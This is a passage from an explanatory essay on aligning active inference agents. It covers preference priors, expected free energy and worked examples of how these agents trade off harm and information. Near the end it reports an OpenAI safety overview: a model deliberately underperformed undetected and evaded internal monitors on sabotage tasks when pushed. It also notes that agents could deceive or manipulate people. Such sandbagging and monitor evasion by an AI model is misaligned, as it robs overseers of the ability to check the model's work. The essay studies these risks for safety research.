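# Aligning active inference agents whose preferences are encoded as prior beliefs

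## How an active inference agent acts on preferences held as prior beliefs

Active inference is a theory of how organisms perceive, learn and act. It came out of neuroscience in the mid-2000s, chiefly through the work of Karl Friston at University College London, and engineers now use it to build artificial agents. According to the theory, perceiving, learning and acting all serve one objective, which is to increase the evidence for the agent's probability model of its world. The agent perceives by fitting its beliefs to its observations, learns by revising the model, and acts so that its next observations will fit the model. Researchers call this self-evidencing.

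The designer of an active inference agent supplies a probability distribution, called the preference prior, that gives high probability to the outcomes the agent should bring about. The agent treats those outcomes as what it expects to observe, and acts to make them happen. The prior takes the place of the reward function used to train most artificial agents that learn to act. A designer writes a reward function to give each outcome a number, and training pushes the agent towards a high total.

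This substitution is relevant to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Some researchers think it makes agents easier to align, while others think it changes nothing or adds new dangers. Much of the disagreement depends on details of how these agents work, which a very small example can show.

Suppose a standard active inference agent controls the heating in a room that is either warm or cold, and an accurate thermometer shows which. The agent's preference prior assigns a probability of 0.9 to "warm" and 0.1 to "cold". For tomorrow morning, the agent can leave the heating off, switch on an old heater that starts four times out of five, or switch on a new heater that always works. With the heating off, its model predicts a warm room with probability 0.3. The agent ranks the old heater first.

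### The model, and how the agent fits beliefs to it

The free energy principle is the broader claim behind the agent design. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) sets it out by dividing the world into a thing, its surroundings and a boundary between them, made of sensory states and active states. The thing's most likely behaviour is then, almost by definition, the behaviour that gives high evidence to a model of how the surroundings affect it. The paper calls this a tautology and builds on it by showing that, under further assumptions about the dynamics, the inside of anything that persists behaves like a set of statistical inferences about the outside. The claim is only about how such things look, and *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) says they "look as if" they were reducing the risk of straying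 from prior preferences. Because this description fits everything that persists, it does not specify any particular goal, and an agent's designer still has to write down a particular model.

That generative model contains observations and hidden states, which the agent never sees directly. It specifies the probability of each observation given each hidden state (the likelihood), the probability of each next state given the present state and the agent's action (the transition probabilities), and a starting belief about the hidden state. In the example, the hidden state is the room's temperature and the observation is the thermometer reading. Because the thermometer is exact, the likelihood gives probability 1 to the reading that matches the temperature. The transition probabilities describe how the heaters affect the temperature.

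When a reading arrives, the agent should revise its belief about the room by Bayes' rule. In models of any size the exact calculation is too expensive, so the agent works with an approximate belief Q(s) and adjusts it to make a quantity called variational free energy as small as possible:

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o | s)]

E_Q is the average under Q. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. It is zero when Q and P match and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The left-hand term is complexity, or how far the new belief has moved from the old one. The right-hand term is accuracy, or how well the new belief accounts for the observation. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, so the agent changes its beliefs only while further change adds more accuracy than complexity. Free energy is useful because it never falls below −ln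 P(o | m), the surprisal of the observation under the model m, and equals it when Q is the exact Bayesian posterior (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025, *Active inference and artificial reasoning*). Lowering free energy therefore improves the beliefs and, through learning and action, raises the evidence for the model.

Suppose the heating was off last night and the thermometer now reads "cold". The agent becomes certain that the room is cold. Accuracy is ln 1, which is zero. Complexity is ln(1/0.7), or 0.357 nats, because the model gave a cold room a probability of 0.7. For a reading of "warm", complexity would have been 1.204 nats. The cold reading scores better on this measure because the model considered it more likely, and the preference for warmth has not yet entered the calculation.

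### From explaining readings to scoring plans

An active inference agent can't observe future outcomes while planning, so it has to average over the observations that a plan would probably produce. It also needs a way to represent its goals. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, describe the usual method, which is to use a second, "biased" generative model that gives high probability to the desired outcomes. The agent then assumes that its goals have been achieved and infers which actions would most probably have led to them.

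Writing π for a plan and P̃ for the biased model, the score is the expected free energy:

G(π) = E_Q(o,s|π)[ln Q(s | π) − ln P̃(o, s)]

Here Q(o, s | π) is the agent's forecast of states and readings under the plan, undistorted by its preferences. Plans with lower scores are better. The score also depends on P̃, which designers usually build in one of two ways.

One puts the preference on hidden states. The biased model is then a preferred distribution over states, P(s; C), multiplied by the ordinary likelihood P(o | s), where C stands for the numbers that specify the preference. Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

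G(π) = KL[Q(s | π) ‖ P(s; C)] + E_Q(s|π)[H[P(o | s)]]

The first term is risk, the divergence of the states the plan is likely to bring about from the preferred ones. The second is ambiguity, the uncertainty about the reading that would remain, on average, even if the state were known. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is certain. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) has the same formula and treats ambiguity as the term added by partial observation, so only risk remains when the agent sees the state directly.

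The other way puts the preference on observations, as P(o; C), and takes the risk there:

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o; C)] + E_Q(s|π)[H[P(o | s)]]

This version has a second form that shows more plainly what the agent is after. Written out, the risk is minus the entropy of the predicted readings, minus the expected log preference. Adding the ambiguity and regrouping gives

G(π) = −E_Q(o|π)[ln P(o; C)] − ( H[Q(o | π)] − E_Q(s|π)[H[P(o | s)]] )

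The large bracket is the total uncertainty about the reading minus the uncertainty that would remain if the state were known. This difference is the expected information gain, which is how much the reading is expected to reduce uncertainty about the state. So expected free energy over observations equals minus expected log preference minus expected information gain. Champion, Bowman and colleagues prove the identity step by step in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. Kouw (2026) uses the same rearrangement in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, and includes the model's unknown parameters among the things the agent can learn about. Learning about parameters is often called novelty.

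A T-shaped maze shows what the information term does. In Kouw's version, the reward is placed at random in the left or right arm, and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which. Over 200 trials, the agent that minimised expected free energy visited the cue every time and then went straight to the correct arm. A comparison planner that put no value on information still reached the reward in 82 per cent of trials, but chose the wrong arm in the rest. The first agent had no instruction to visit the cue, and did so because finding out where the reward was would lower its expected free energy.

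### Why an 80 per cent chance outranks certainty

With an exact thermometer, the ambiguity is zero for every plan, so expected free energy equals risk. For the old heater, the risk is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044 nats. The table lists all three plans, with values in nats rounded to three decimal places.

| Plan | Chance of "warm" | Expected log preference | Information gain | Risk |
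|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old heater | 0.8 | −0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| New heater | 1.0 | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Heating off | 0.3 | −1.643 | 0.611 | 1.033 |

An agent that maximised expected log preference would take the new heater. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, call this cross-entropy planning and show that it amounts to maximising expected reward, with log preference as the reward. They distinguish it from planning that minimises risk and from planning that uses the full expected free energy. The thermometer example shows that the distinction matters even with two outcomes and no ambiguity.

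Because the divergence measures mismatch with the preferred probability of 0.9, a plan that brought warmth with probability exactly 0.9 would have zero risk, and any plan with a probability between about 0.74 and 1 has lower risk than one that makes warmth certain. Read this way, the preference prior means something closer to "nine warm mornings in ten" than to "warm is much better than cold", so a designer who meant the latter has specified the wrong preference.

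In the table, the old heater loses 0.44 nats of expected log preference relative to the new one but gains 0.50 nats of information, since the agent will find out in the morning whether the heater started. It is odd to reward the agent for this information, because the agent creates the uncertainty itself by picking the unreliable heater, and nothing it learns is of any further use. In the maze, the cue resolved uncertainty about a fact that was already fixed and that mattered for the next step.

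How much this matters depends on how sharp the preference is. If "warm" has a prior probability of 0.999, the new heater's risk falls to 0.001 nats and the old heater's rises to 0.882. Kouw's experiments use a similarly sharp goal prior, with 0.998 on the reward, so the effect hardly arises there. It also depends on how the agent uses the scores to choose a plan. Under the standard rule, a plan's probability is proportional to exp(−G), if nothing else separates the plans. With the original preference, that gives 43 per cent for the old heater, 41 for the new one and 16 for leaving the heating off. An agent that samples from these probabilities uses the two heaters almost equally often, while one that always takes the most probable plan uses the old heater every night.

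The information term decides the ranking, but its origin is disputed. Millidge and colleagues reject the common presentation of expected free energy in active inference papers as simply the free energy of the future. When they extend variational free energy to future observations in what they consider the natural way, the information term has the opposite sign, and the resulting agent avoids exploring. Expected free energy equals their quantity minus the information gain, so they conclude that the drive to explore is there by construction. In the thermometer example, where inference is exact, their quantity reduces to minus expected log preference, and an agent that minimised it would choose the new heater. There is little disagreement on the narrower mathematical point, and *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) also holds that variational free energy is a bound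 on surprisal and that expected free energy is not a bound.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) have since tried to close the gap in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. They multiply the ordinary predictive model by a preference prior and further "epistemic priors", and show that minimising variational free energy on the product yields the expected free energy of the plans plus a complexity cost. Planning and perception then follow the same principle. But the epistemic priors are unusual because each depends on beliefs the agent is still computing, and the derivation doesn't require a designer to include them. Kouw derives the same plans by requiring the agent to gain at least a certain amount of information, which puts a weight γ on the information term. The result is expected free energy when γ = 1, and the agent has no curiosity when γ = 0. With γ set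 by hand in the thermometer example, the agent chooses the old heater only when γ is above roughly 0.88.

The reconstruction by Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries is elegant, but the objection of 2020 still seems to apply in a milder form. A designer can have good reasons to include the information term, as in the maze, but including it is still the designer's choice. The term is measured in nats, as are the preferences. Under the 0.9 prior, a warm reading is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, more than a cold one, and that difference determines how much warmth the agent will give up for a nat of information. A designer could set the prior to 0.9 without intending that trade-off.

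### Preferences over readings and preferences over rooms

So far it has made no difference whether the agent prefers a warm room or a "warm" reading. Champion and colleagues note that the two risks are equal when each state produces its own reading without error. With a less accurate thermometer, the two risks differ.

If the reading is correct only six times in ten, whatever the temperature, the ambiguity is 0.673 nats for every plan, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the preference is about the room, the risks are unchanged and the agent still picks the old heater. Suppose the same 0.9 preference is about the reading instead. The new heater produces a "warm" reading with probability 0.6 and the old one with probability 0.56, both far short of 0.9. The risks are 0.311 and 0.386 nats respectively, so the agent picks the new heater. Its choice changes only because the preference applies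 to a different variable.

Any preference over states can be translated into a preference over readings, but the reverse translation can fail. With this thermometer, a preference that assigns probability 0.9 to a warm room implies one that assigns 0.58 to a "warm" reading. Under that translated preference, the two heaters have the same risk to four decimal places, so the translation has lost much of the original preference. Champion and colleagues try the reverse with the same likelihood, 0.6 and 0.4, and ask which preference over states would make the first reading appear with probability 0.8. Solving for it gives 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. A target of 0.9 gives 2.5 and −1.5. Even in a warm room, this thermometer reads "warm" with probability only 0.6, so no preference over states can produce either target.

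An earlier synthesis, *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), allows the swap from preferences over states to preferences over outcomes by assuming that a certain divergence between predicted and true beliefs is small. Champion and colleagues show that, when the preferences are compatible, the version over states is an upper bound on the version over observations. They add that agents of either kind work well. Problems arise when someone treats the two versions as interchangeable or wants both kinds of preferences in the same agent.

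Given this mathematics, preferences seem safer when specified over states than over readings, as Champion and colleagues note. But this may not be possible in practice. If the agent has learned its hidden states with a deep neural network, they may be entangled and hard to interpret, and nobody may know which of them represents a warm room. A preference can always be specified over thermometer readings instead, but the agent could then satisfy it by warming the thermometer rather than the room.

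### A preference is not a prediction

An active inference agent's generative model includes two distributions over observations, which the term "prior belief" can lead readers to confuse. The marginal likelihood, P(o | m), is a forecast obtained by averaging the likelihood over the states that the model considers possible. The preference prior, P(o; C), is the agent's target for the same observations. For example, with the heating off, "cold" might have a probability of 0.7 under the forecast and 0.1 under the preference prior. A cold reading would then have a surprisal of 0.357 nats under the forecast and 2.303 nats under the preference prior.

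Champion and colleagues trace how researchers came to confuse the preference distribution with the marginal likelihood. Many papers shortened the preference distribution from P(o|C) to P(o), which also denotes the marginal likelihood when the model is left implicit. Some went further. A 2019 paper by Thomas Parr and Friston equated the preference distribution with the model evidence (another name for the marginal likelihood) and compared the agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm what he already believes. Champion and colleagues answer that the marginal likelihood is the only distribution over observations inside the generative model, so the preference distribution, which is different, must lie outside it. They treat it as a target against which the agent compares its forecast.

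Their appendix takes the step that the older derivations seem to need and assumes that the biased model and the ordinary model share the same likelihood and the same inferences from readings to states. Those two assumptions imply that the distribution of states the agent believes in is the same as the distribution it prefers, so the agent could not want the world to be different from how it believes the world is.

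Using preferences as starting beliefs would distort the agent's perception, as the example of the unreliable thermometer shows. The heating was off, so the agent thinks a warm room has probability 0.3. A reading of "cold" lowers that to 0.22. If the agent started from its preference of 0.9 instead, the same reading would leave it believing the room was warm with probability 0.86, and it would have little reason to switch on a heater. Millidge and colleagues share this concern, and propose keeping an accurate model for inference and prediction and making a temporary, biased copy for planning.

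The marginal likelihood is easy to confuse with the target distribution because an organism that has settled into its niche usually observes what it needs to observe. A fish, for example, expects to be in water and needs to be there. Champion and colleagues grant that the two distributions may coincide in such a steady state. But a system is not always in its steady state, and a newly installed heating controller has no niche to have settled into. For a built agent, the marginal likelihood comes from data, while a person specifies the target.

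Friston and colleagues still describe preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning. This is defensible if "prior" only means that the agent holds these preferences before it plans, but it would be wrong if it meant that the agent expects those outcomes to happen.

### Who sets the distribution

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do, so someone has to choose their preference distribution beforehand. They also note that the question of how to specify it has received "hardly any attention". In many applications, designers have simply used the reward signal of an existing benchmark as the preferred observation.

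Their own experiment varied the preference prior and kept the task the same. Agents had to cross a grid of nine tiles from one corner to the opposite one. Their preferences were either "hard", with nearly all the probability on a single tile, or "soft", with the probability spread according to distance. They had either a new intermediate target for each step or only the final target. Ten agents of each kind each ran for 200 episodes. With hard intermediate targets, every agent succeeded from the eighth episode onwards. Without intermediate targets, performance collapsed at around the fiftieth episode and then recovered, with at least 60 per cent of agents arriving in most later episodes. But these agents found all six of the shortest routes, while the guided ones settled on one. All four designs express the wish to reach the far corner, but even on a nine-tile grid with one undisputed goal,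 they differ in how reliably the agent gets there and how much it learns about its surroundings.

Leaving out a preference is also a design choice. In the framework of *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022), an agent with no preference about a variable is treated as preferring whatever it predicts, so the risk for that variable is zero. If the thermometer agent's designer left out the electricity bill, the agent would accept any bill. With a uniform preference over bills, the agent would find all bills equally welcome, and only information gain would determine how they affected its choice of plan. It would then lean towards plans whose bills were hard to predict and would teach it something.

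Da Costa and colleagues, who work within the active inference programme, write that the agent's world model supplies its preferences and that its behaviour follows from that model alone. Simulating aligned behaviour therefore comes down to choosing the right kind of generative model, which they call an open problem. Their description fits poorly with that of Champion and colleagues, who place the preferences outside the generative model. In the planners that Kouw and Nuijten's groups build, each description is partly right. The designer multiplies the preference prior onto the model's predictions of the future as an extra factor. The prior has the same notation and units as those predictions, but removing it would not change how the agent perceives the room.

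The factor that encodes preferences can also be read as a reward in different notation, since its logarithm can serve as a reward function. If that reading is right, the designer still faces the old problem of writing down what people want. Others hope that if a preference is a probability distribution, an agent can be uncertain about it, infer it from the people around it and share it with other agents, as it does with its beliefs about its surroundings. The two camps disagree about who should set the distribution and whether placing it inside the world model gains anything.

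## The case that a preferred distribution is safer than a reward to maximise

Much of the worry about reward maximisers is that, by pushing one number as high as possible, they may sacrifice everything it leaves out. An agent that matches a distribution can stop once its forecast fits the preferred distribution, because it has nothing more to gain. Active inference researchers also argue that such an agent is cautious by design, and that people can inspect its model to see why it acts as it does.

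### Many constraints and one score

In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper largely from the company VERSES, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that grades every outcome by how likely it is that "this would happen to me". Its preferences can be precise, such as not being eaten, or loose, such as coffee over tea in the morning. On this account, reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and hardly any preference among the rest. Instead of pursuing reward, an active inference agent tries to satisfy many constraints at once. They call this satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough.

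The case rests on a mathematical difference between matching a distribution and maximising reward, which *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019) points out. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) argues that active inference agents maximise the probability of their inputs instead of matching a distribution. The two descriptions differ by the ambiguity term. When an agent sees outcomes exactly, as in the examples below, this term is zero and "matching" is accurate.

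The constraints can be traded off against each other, because expected free energy is a single number. If the agent's preferences about different variables are independent, and its forecasts of them are too, the risks add up. Breaking a constraint then adds some number of nats to the total, and the agent can still choose a plan that breaks one if the plan does well enough on the others.

### A preferred rate of harm

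Suppose the designer of a warehouse robot gives "a person is harmed" a preferred probability of 0.01, meaning that harm should be rare. A plan that harms someone one time in a hundred matches this preference exactly, so its risk is zero. A plan that never harms anyone has a risk of ln(1/0.99), or 0.010 nats. An agent that minimises risk therefore chooses the plan that sometimes hurts people. It would also prefer a plan with any other harm rate between zero and about 2.7 per cent to the harmless plan.

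| Chance of harm under the plan | Risk if preferred probability is 0.01 | Risk if preferred probability is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 0.492 |
| 10% | 0.144 | 1.056 |

The margin is only 0.010 nats, so an agent that samples its plans would pick the harmless plan and the 1 per cent plan about equally often. A defender could fairly say that the agent tolerates harm rather than seeks it. But the tolerance grows when other preferences also affect the choice of plan.

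Suppose the robot also controls the warehouse temperature, and its designer finds four settings equally acceptable and gives each a preferred probability of 0.25. A satisficer would be content with any of them, but this agent prefers to vary the temperature evenly over all four, which has no risk, because holding one setting for certain has a risk of ln 4, or 1.386 nats. It would accept a 45 per cent chance of harming someone to get that variety. Lowering the preferred probability of harm to one in a million only reduces the chance it would accept to about 13 per cent, since the penalty grows logarithmically as the preferred probability falls. Reducing the chance it would accept to 1 per cent takes a preferred probability of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁶³.

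The designer could fix this by merging the four settings into one outcome, "comfortable", and encoding no finer preferences. The agent would then be indifferent among the settings, which is satisficing in Simon's sense. But this indifference comes from the choice of variables, and a reward function that gave all four settings the same value would also produce it.

The obvious way to lower the harm rate is to sharpen the preference, but this moves the agent towards maximising reward. The entropy part of risk is at most 0.693 nats for two outcomes, while log preferences have no lower bound. As preferences sharpen, the log preferences therefore dominate, and the agent ends up ranking plans by expected log preference alone. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves that in the limit of infinitely sharp preferences, with known transition probabilities and exact inference,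 a standard agent maximises reward one step ahead and a recursive planner does so over any finite horizon. Setting the preferred probability of harm to exactly zero doesn't help either, because every plan with any chance of harm then has infinite risk. In a real warehouse that is probably every plan, so the agent can't rank them.

The designer must therefore choose between a loose preference, which lets the agent tolerate harm, and a sharp one, which makes it a maximiser again. A safety constraint strict enough to rely on is a very precise preference for one outcome alongside looser preferences for others. This is awkward for the white paper, which defines reinforcement learning in nearly the same way.

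Moderately sharp preferences don't obviously avoid the problems of maximisation. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) starts from an agent that maximises expected utility, limits how much information it can process while deliberating, and derives a preference distribution and a divergence to minimise. When the agent fully observes the state, it behaves exactly like an active inference agent. On this derivation, an agent with moderately sharp preferences is a maximiser with limited deliberation rather than an agent content with a good enough outcome.

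A more promising reply changes the objective. In *Chance-Constrained Active Inference*, van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues (2021) borrow a method from control engineering in which the designer specifies a safe region and a maximum probability, ε, of being outside it. They write that such limits "cannot directly be encoded in terms of prior beliefs", which concedes that the preference prior alone is not enough. The constraint has no effect if the agent's forecast probability of being outside the region is at most ε. If the probability is higher, the method scales it down and scales up the probability inside until exactly ε remains outside, and the agent infers its actions from the corrected forecast. With ε at 0.01, the harmless plan carries no penalty, and the agent no longer prefers a 1 per cent harm rate.

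The cap still permits harm up to the limit, and an agent whose other goals favour dangerous actions will tend to reach that limit. In the simulations by van de Laar and colleagues, the observed rate of violations was close to the specified rate. A chance constraint is meant to do this, but it means the designer has to choose ε as an acceptable rate of harm. The method also assumes that the agent sees the current state and knows the parameters of its model. It replaces expected free energy with the Bethe free energy, a related quantity that doesn't reward seeking information unless the designer adds a term for it. So the improvement comes from a constraint that is separate from the preference prior, and a designer could put a similar cap on a reward maximiser.

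### Caution and clarifying questions

The claim that active inference agents are cautious rests on the same risk term. Da Costa and colleagues point out in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* that this direction of the divergence is mode-seeking, so it heavily penalises plans that put probability where the preferred distribution has almost none. For the warehouse robot, a plan that was certain to hurt someone would have a risk of 4.6 nats if the preferred distribution gave that outcome a probability of 0.01, and 13.8 nats if it gave it one in a million.

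A preferred distribution disfavours by default any outcome that its designer forgot to favour, because preferred probabilities must sum to one and raising some lowers the rest. A reward function typically gives forgotten outcomes a reward of zero, which makes them neutral. This protection covers only the variables for which the designer has set a preference. Disfavouring improbable outcomes can also be unsafe. If the prior makes it improbable that a person presses the stop button, a cautious agent will avoid having it pressed.

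*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that an agent minimising expected free energy is averse to losses, while one maximising expected reward is not. In its example, another T-shaped maze, one arm pays $1,000 for each step the agent spends there and the other costs $1,000 per step. With two moves, the agent can read a cue and then collect a certain $1,000, or go straight into an arm and end up with either $2,000 or nothing, at even odds. Both options average $1,000, so a reward maximiser has no reason to favour the cue. A bonus for information doesn't change that, because entering an arm reveals as much as the cue does. According to the paper, the active inference agent reads the cue first.

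The preferences listed in the paper don't seem to produce this result. Up to a shared constant, they are a log preference of 1,000 for the good arm, −1,000 for the bad arm and 0 elsewhere. On the first move, reading the cue and entering an arm each lead to two equally likely states, so the entropies are equal, and the average log preference is zero for both. Neither option is ambiguous, because each location shows exactly what is there. After either first move, the agent can collect the reward on the second. The two options therefore tie under expected free energy too.

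A slightly larger penalty for the loss would break the tie. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that with a reward of −1,001 for the loss and −1 for waiting in the middle, the reward maximiser behaves like their agent. They object that nobody can say whether the right figure is −1,001 or −1,005, and that tuning rewards by hand is hard in complex environments. This is a fair objection to reward functions, but a designer who sets log preferences has to choose the same numbers.

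The other half of the caution claim is that an agent in an ambiguous situation will try to find out what is going on. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that asks clarifying questions about a request before acting on it. Their argument is conceptual, since agents that can model people in the way they propose don't exist yet, but we can still use the formula to work out when such an assistant would ask.

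Suppose a user tells the assistant to delete the old draft, and two files fit the description equally well. The preferred probability of deleting the right file is 0.99. Guessing has a risk of 1.614 nats. Asking, getting a truthful answer and deleting the right file has a risk of 0.010 nats. The assistant asks if interrupting the user adds less risk than the difference, which depends on the preferred probability of interruptions. If that probability is below about 0.17, the assistant guesses, despite an even chance of deleting the wrong file. If it is 95 per cent sure which file the user means, it asks only when the preferred probability of interruptions is about 0.49 or more. At 99 per cent, it prefers to go ahead even if interrupting adds no risk, because its preference prior specifies a 1 per cent error rate.

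This calculation assumes that the assistant can plan to choose its next action based on an answer it hasn't received yet. The standard agent scores fixed sequences of actions, which can't change in response to an answer, so only the credit for information could lead it to ask. The white paper treats the more capable planning as a separate stage of development, in which the agent considers how each action would change its own beliefs as well as the world.

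Asking questions is also a gentle way to get information, but the score doesn't favour gentle methods as such. Settling an even, two-way uncertainty is worth 0.693 nats to an agent with a flat preference over the possible results. With a preferred probability of harm of 0.01, that would offset the penalty for an experiment with a 28 per cent chance of hurting someone. Timing makes this worse, because in a new environment, according to Da Costa and colleagues, the drive to reduce ambiguity dominates until the agent knows enough to assess risk. That order is reassuring if the agent explores by asking people questions, but a robot that explores an unfamiliar chemical store by opening containers would have the strongest drive to open them when it knew least about the dangers.

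An agent that avoids ambiguity also prefers places where its sensors are informative, so it may neglect a hazard that only shows up in noisy readings. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues compare this bias to searching for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. What an agent learns by asking people questions can also be used for other purposes. Da Costa and colleagues warn that a competitive agent could use a good model of others to manipulate or deceive them, and that even a benevolent one might tell white lies.

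So the claim holds best when the agent's preference prior is sound, the question is easy to ask and the planner can use the answer. Under those conditions, a reward maximiser that planned equally well would also ask, because the answer would raise its expected reward.

### Reading the agent's model

The white paper by Friston and colleagues describes current AI systems as largely "black boxes". An active inference agent, by contrast, has a model of explicit states with probabilities. People can query that model and review its inferences after something goes wrong, which may help them find and measure bias. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues add that two such agents can behave differently only if their models differ, so the user can write the agent's goals into the model and know where to find them.

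For small models this is true. A reader can work out by hand why the heating controller in the earlier example picks the unreliable heater, and what preference would make it choose the other one. That is an advantage over a network trained on reward, whose designers may have to guess what it has learned to pursue. But the white paper acknowledges that prejudice in the data will produce biased systems whatever the technology, and that narrowly technical means won't solve the problem.

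Size is the greater difficulty, and supporters of active inference disagree about it. Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, agrees that active inference is a good basis for safe AI. But in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025), he argues that the usual tables of numbers become opaque in complex environments, where an encoded preference is "no more transparent than neural network weights". He proposes writing the agent's model in English and having a large language model do the reasoning.

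Each of Wen's agents holds four sets of sentences, which replace the usual tables:

- The observation model links hidden states to what the agent should see. His examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles about coloured grids: if a pattern is symmetrical about the diagonal, matching elements should appear on either side of it.
- The transition model describes the effects of actions, such as the effect of rotating a grid.
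- The preferences are value statements, for example that a solution should be simple and fit every test case.
- The initial beliefs are assumptions for starting a task, such as that most puzzles involve geometric changes.

When an observation arrives, the language model assesses free energy in words twice, once by weighing accuracy against complexity and once by weighing how far its beliefs are from the correct ones against how well the model explains the observation. The two formulas are equivalent, so the assessments should agree, and the agent keeps revising until they do. It then drafts several plans and ranks them by expected free energy, once by information gained plus preferences met and once by ambiguity plus risk.

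Many such agents form a hierarchy with human values at the top. Each agent passes preferences to those below it, along with a degree of confidence that sets how firmly each preference acts as a command. Lower agents report prediction errors back up. An agent with a plan can carry it out, hand it to a subordinate with a good record, or advertise for a new subordinate. Wen puts safety constraints in the agents' starting prompts, where the agents can't change them. He argues that the hierarchy keeps failures contained, because a lower agent's error can't spread without approval from above, and because several agents can check an important decision.

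When an agent's prediction errors stop falling, a high-level agent creates new agents with different initial beliefs and preferences to get the system improving again. This fits badly with the rest of the design, in which Wen says that preferences passed down the hierarchy stay consistent with human values at the top. He doesn't explain what would keep the newly written preferences consistent, beyond the fixed constraints in the prompts and the fact that people could read them.

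Wen proposes tests but reports no results. He would extend ARC to measure how agents respond to human feedback during a task, how far they drift from their original constraints under pressure to perform, and how human-like their reasoning reads. He calls his predictions hypothetical, and lists the resources needed to reason in language and coordination between many agents among the possible problems. Scoring how human-like the reasoning reads is a weak test of transparency, since an agent could do well with a fluent explanation that had no bearing on what it did.

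That possibility is the main problem with the design. An ordinary active inference agent scores plans using its preference prior, so the prior governs which plan it chooses. In Wen's version, the preference is a sentence in the input to a language model, and the model's computation determines what effect that sentence has. Agreement between two verbal estimates of free energy shows that the text is consistent with itself. Wen raises a similar objection to Constitutional AI, a method that trains language models on written principles, when he says that a model may learn to produce safe-sounding answers that don't reflect its behaviour. He thinks active inference offers stronger guarantees because of its variational mathematics, but those guarantees apply to an agent that calculates free energy, and his agents only estimate it in prose.

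Recent evidence from language models gives some reason for concern. Developers already monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this monitoring is less effective for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

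These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. The company found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Astra is also not an active inference agent, and a chain of thought differs from a maintained list of beliefs and preferences. But Wen's agents would run on language models, which would write the agents' stated beliefs. OpenAI's findings suggest that such text can become a poorer guide to behaviour as models grow more capable, and the company concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading it.

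The underlying models may also come to do more of their reasoning outside language. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, networks that pass their internal signals through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable. An agent built on such a model could still print its beliefs in English, but people could read less of the reasoning that connects those beliefs to its actions.

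To test how much the sentences matter, an experimenter could rewrite one of an agent's preferences and check whether its plans change as the new wording implies. The experimenter could also keep the preferences fixed and check whether the plans change when the agent has something to gain by ignoring those preferences. Wen's measures of response to feedback and of drift from the original constraints would partly test this, if someone built the system and ran them.

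## The case for agents that learn human preferences as part of their world model

In all these systems, a designer writes the agent's preferences, as numbers or as English sentences. Da Costa and colleagues propose that the agent learn them from people instead. On their account, a person's generative model describes how things ought to go from that person's point of view, and the person acts to make the world fit it. An agent that inferred this model would therefore know what the person wants and could act to bring it about.

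Most active inference agents adjust the numbers in a model whose variables a designer chose. An agent that learns human preferences as part of its world model would also have to discover which variables there are and how they affect each other, which researchers call structure learning. It would have to learn the structure of the models in people's heads as well as that of its own surroundings. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others theory of mind. Da Costa and colleagues call an agent with this ability "empathetic", which here doesn't imply goodwill.

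To learn someone's model, the agent estimates what the person has seen and watches what they do. It assumes that the person minimises expected free energy, or pursues some other objective, and infers which model would produce those actions. Computational psychiatrists do this on a small scale when they fit several models to a patient's choices and keep the one that explains them best. This is much easier if the agent assumes that the person's model is the same as its own, but a robot can't safely assume that about a human.

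No existing agent can infer a model of a different kind from its own, but Da Costa and colleagues cite progress on structure learning. One system, AXIOM, mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps of play by building models of the objects in them. Those objects have no preferences, so AXIOM is evidence that agents can learn a world model, but not that they can learn human preferences as part of it.

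### Well-being as evidence for a person's model

Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being at time t as

well-being(t) = ln P(d) = −harm(t)

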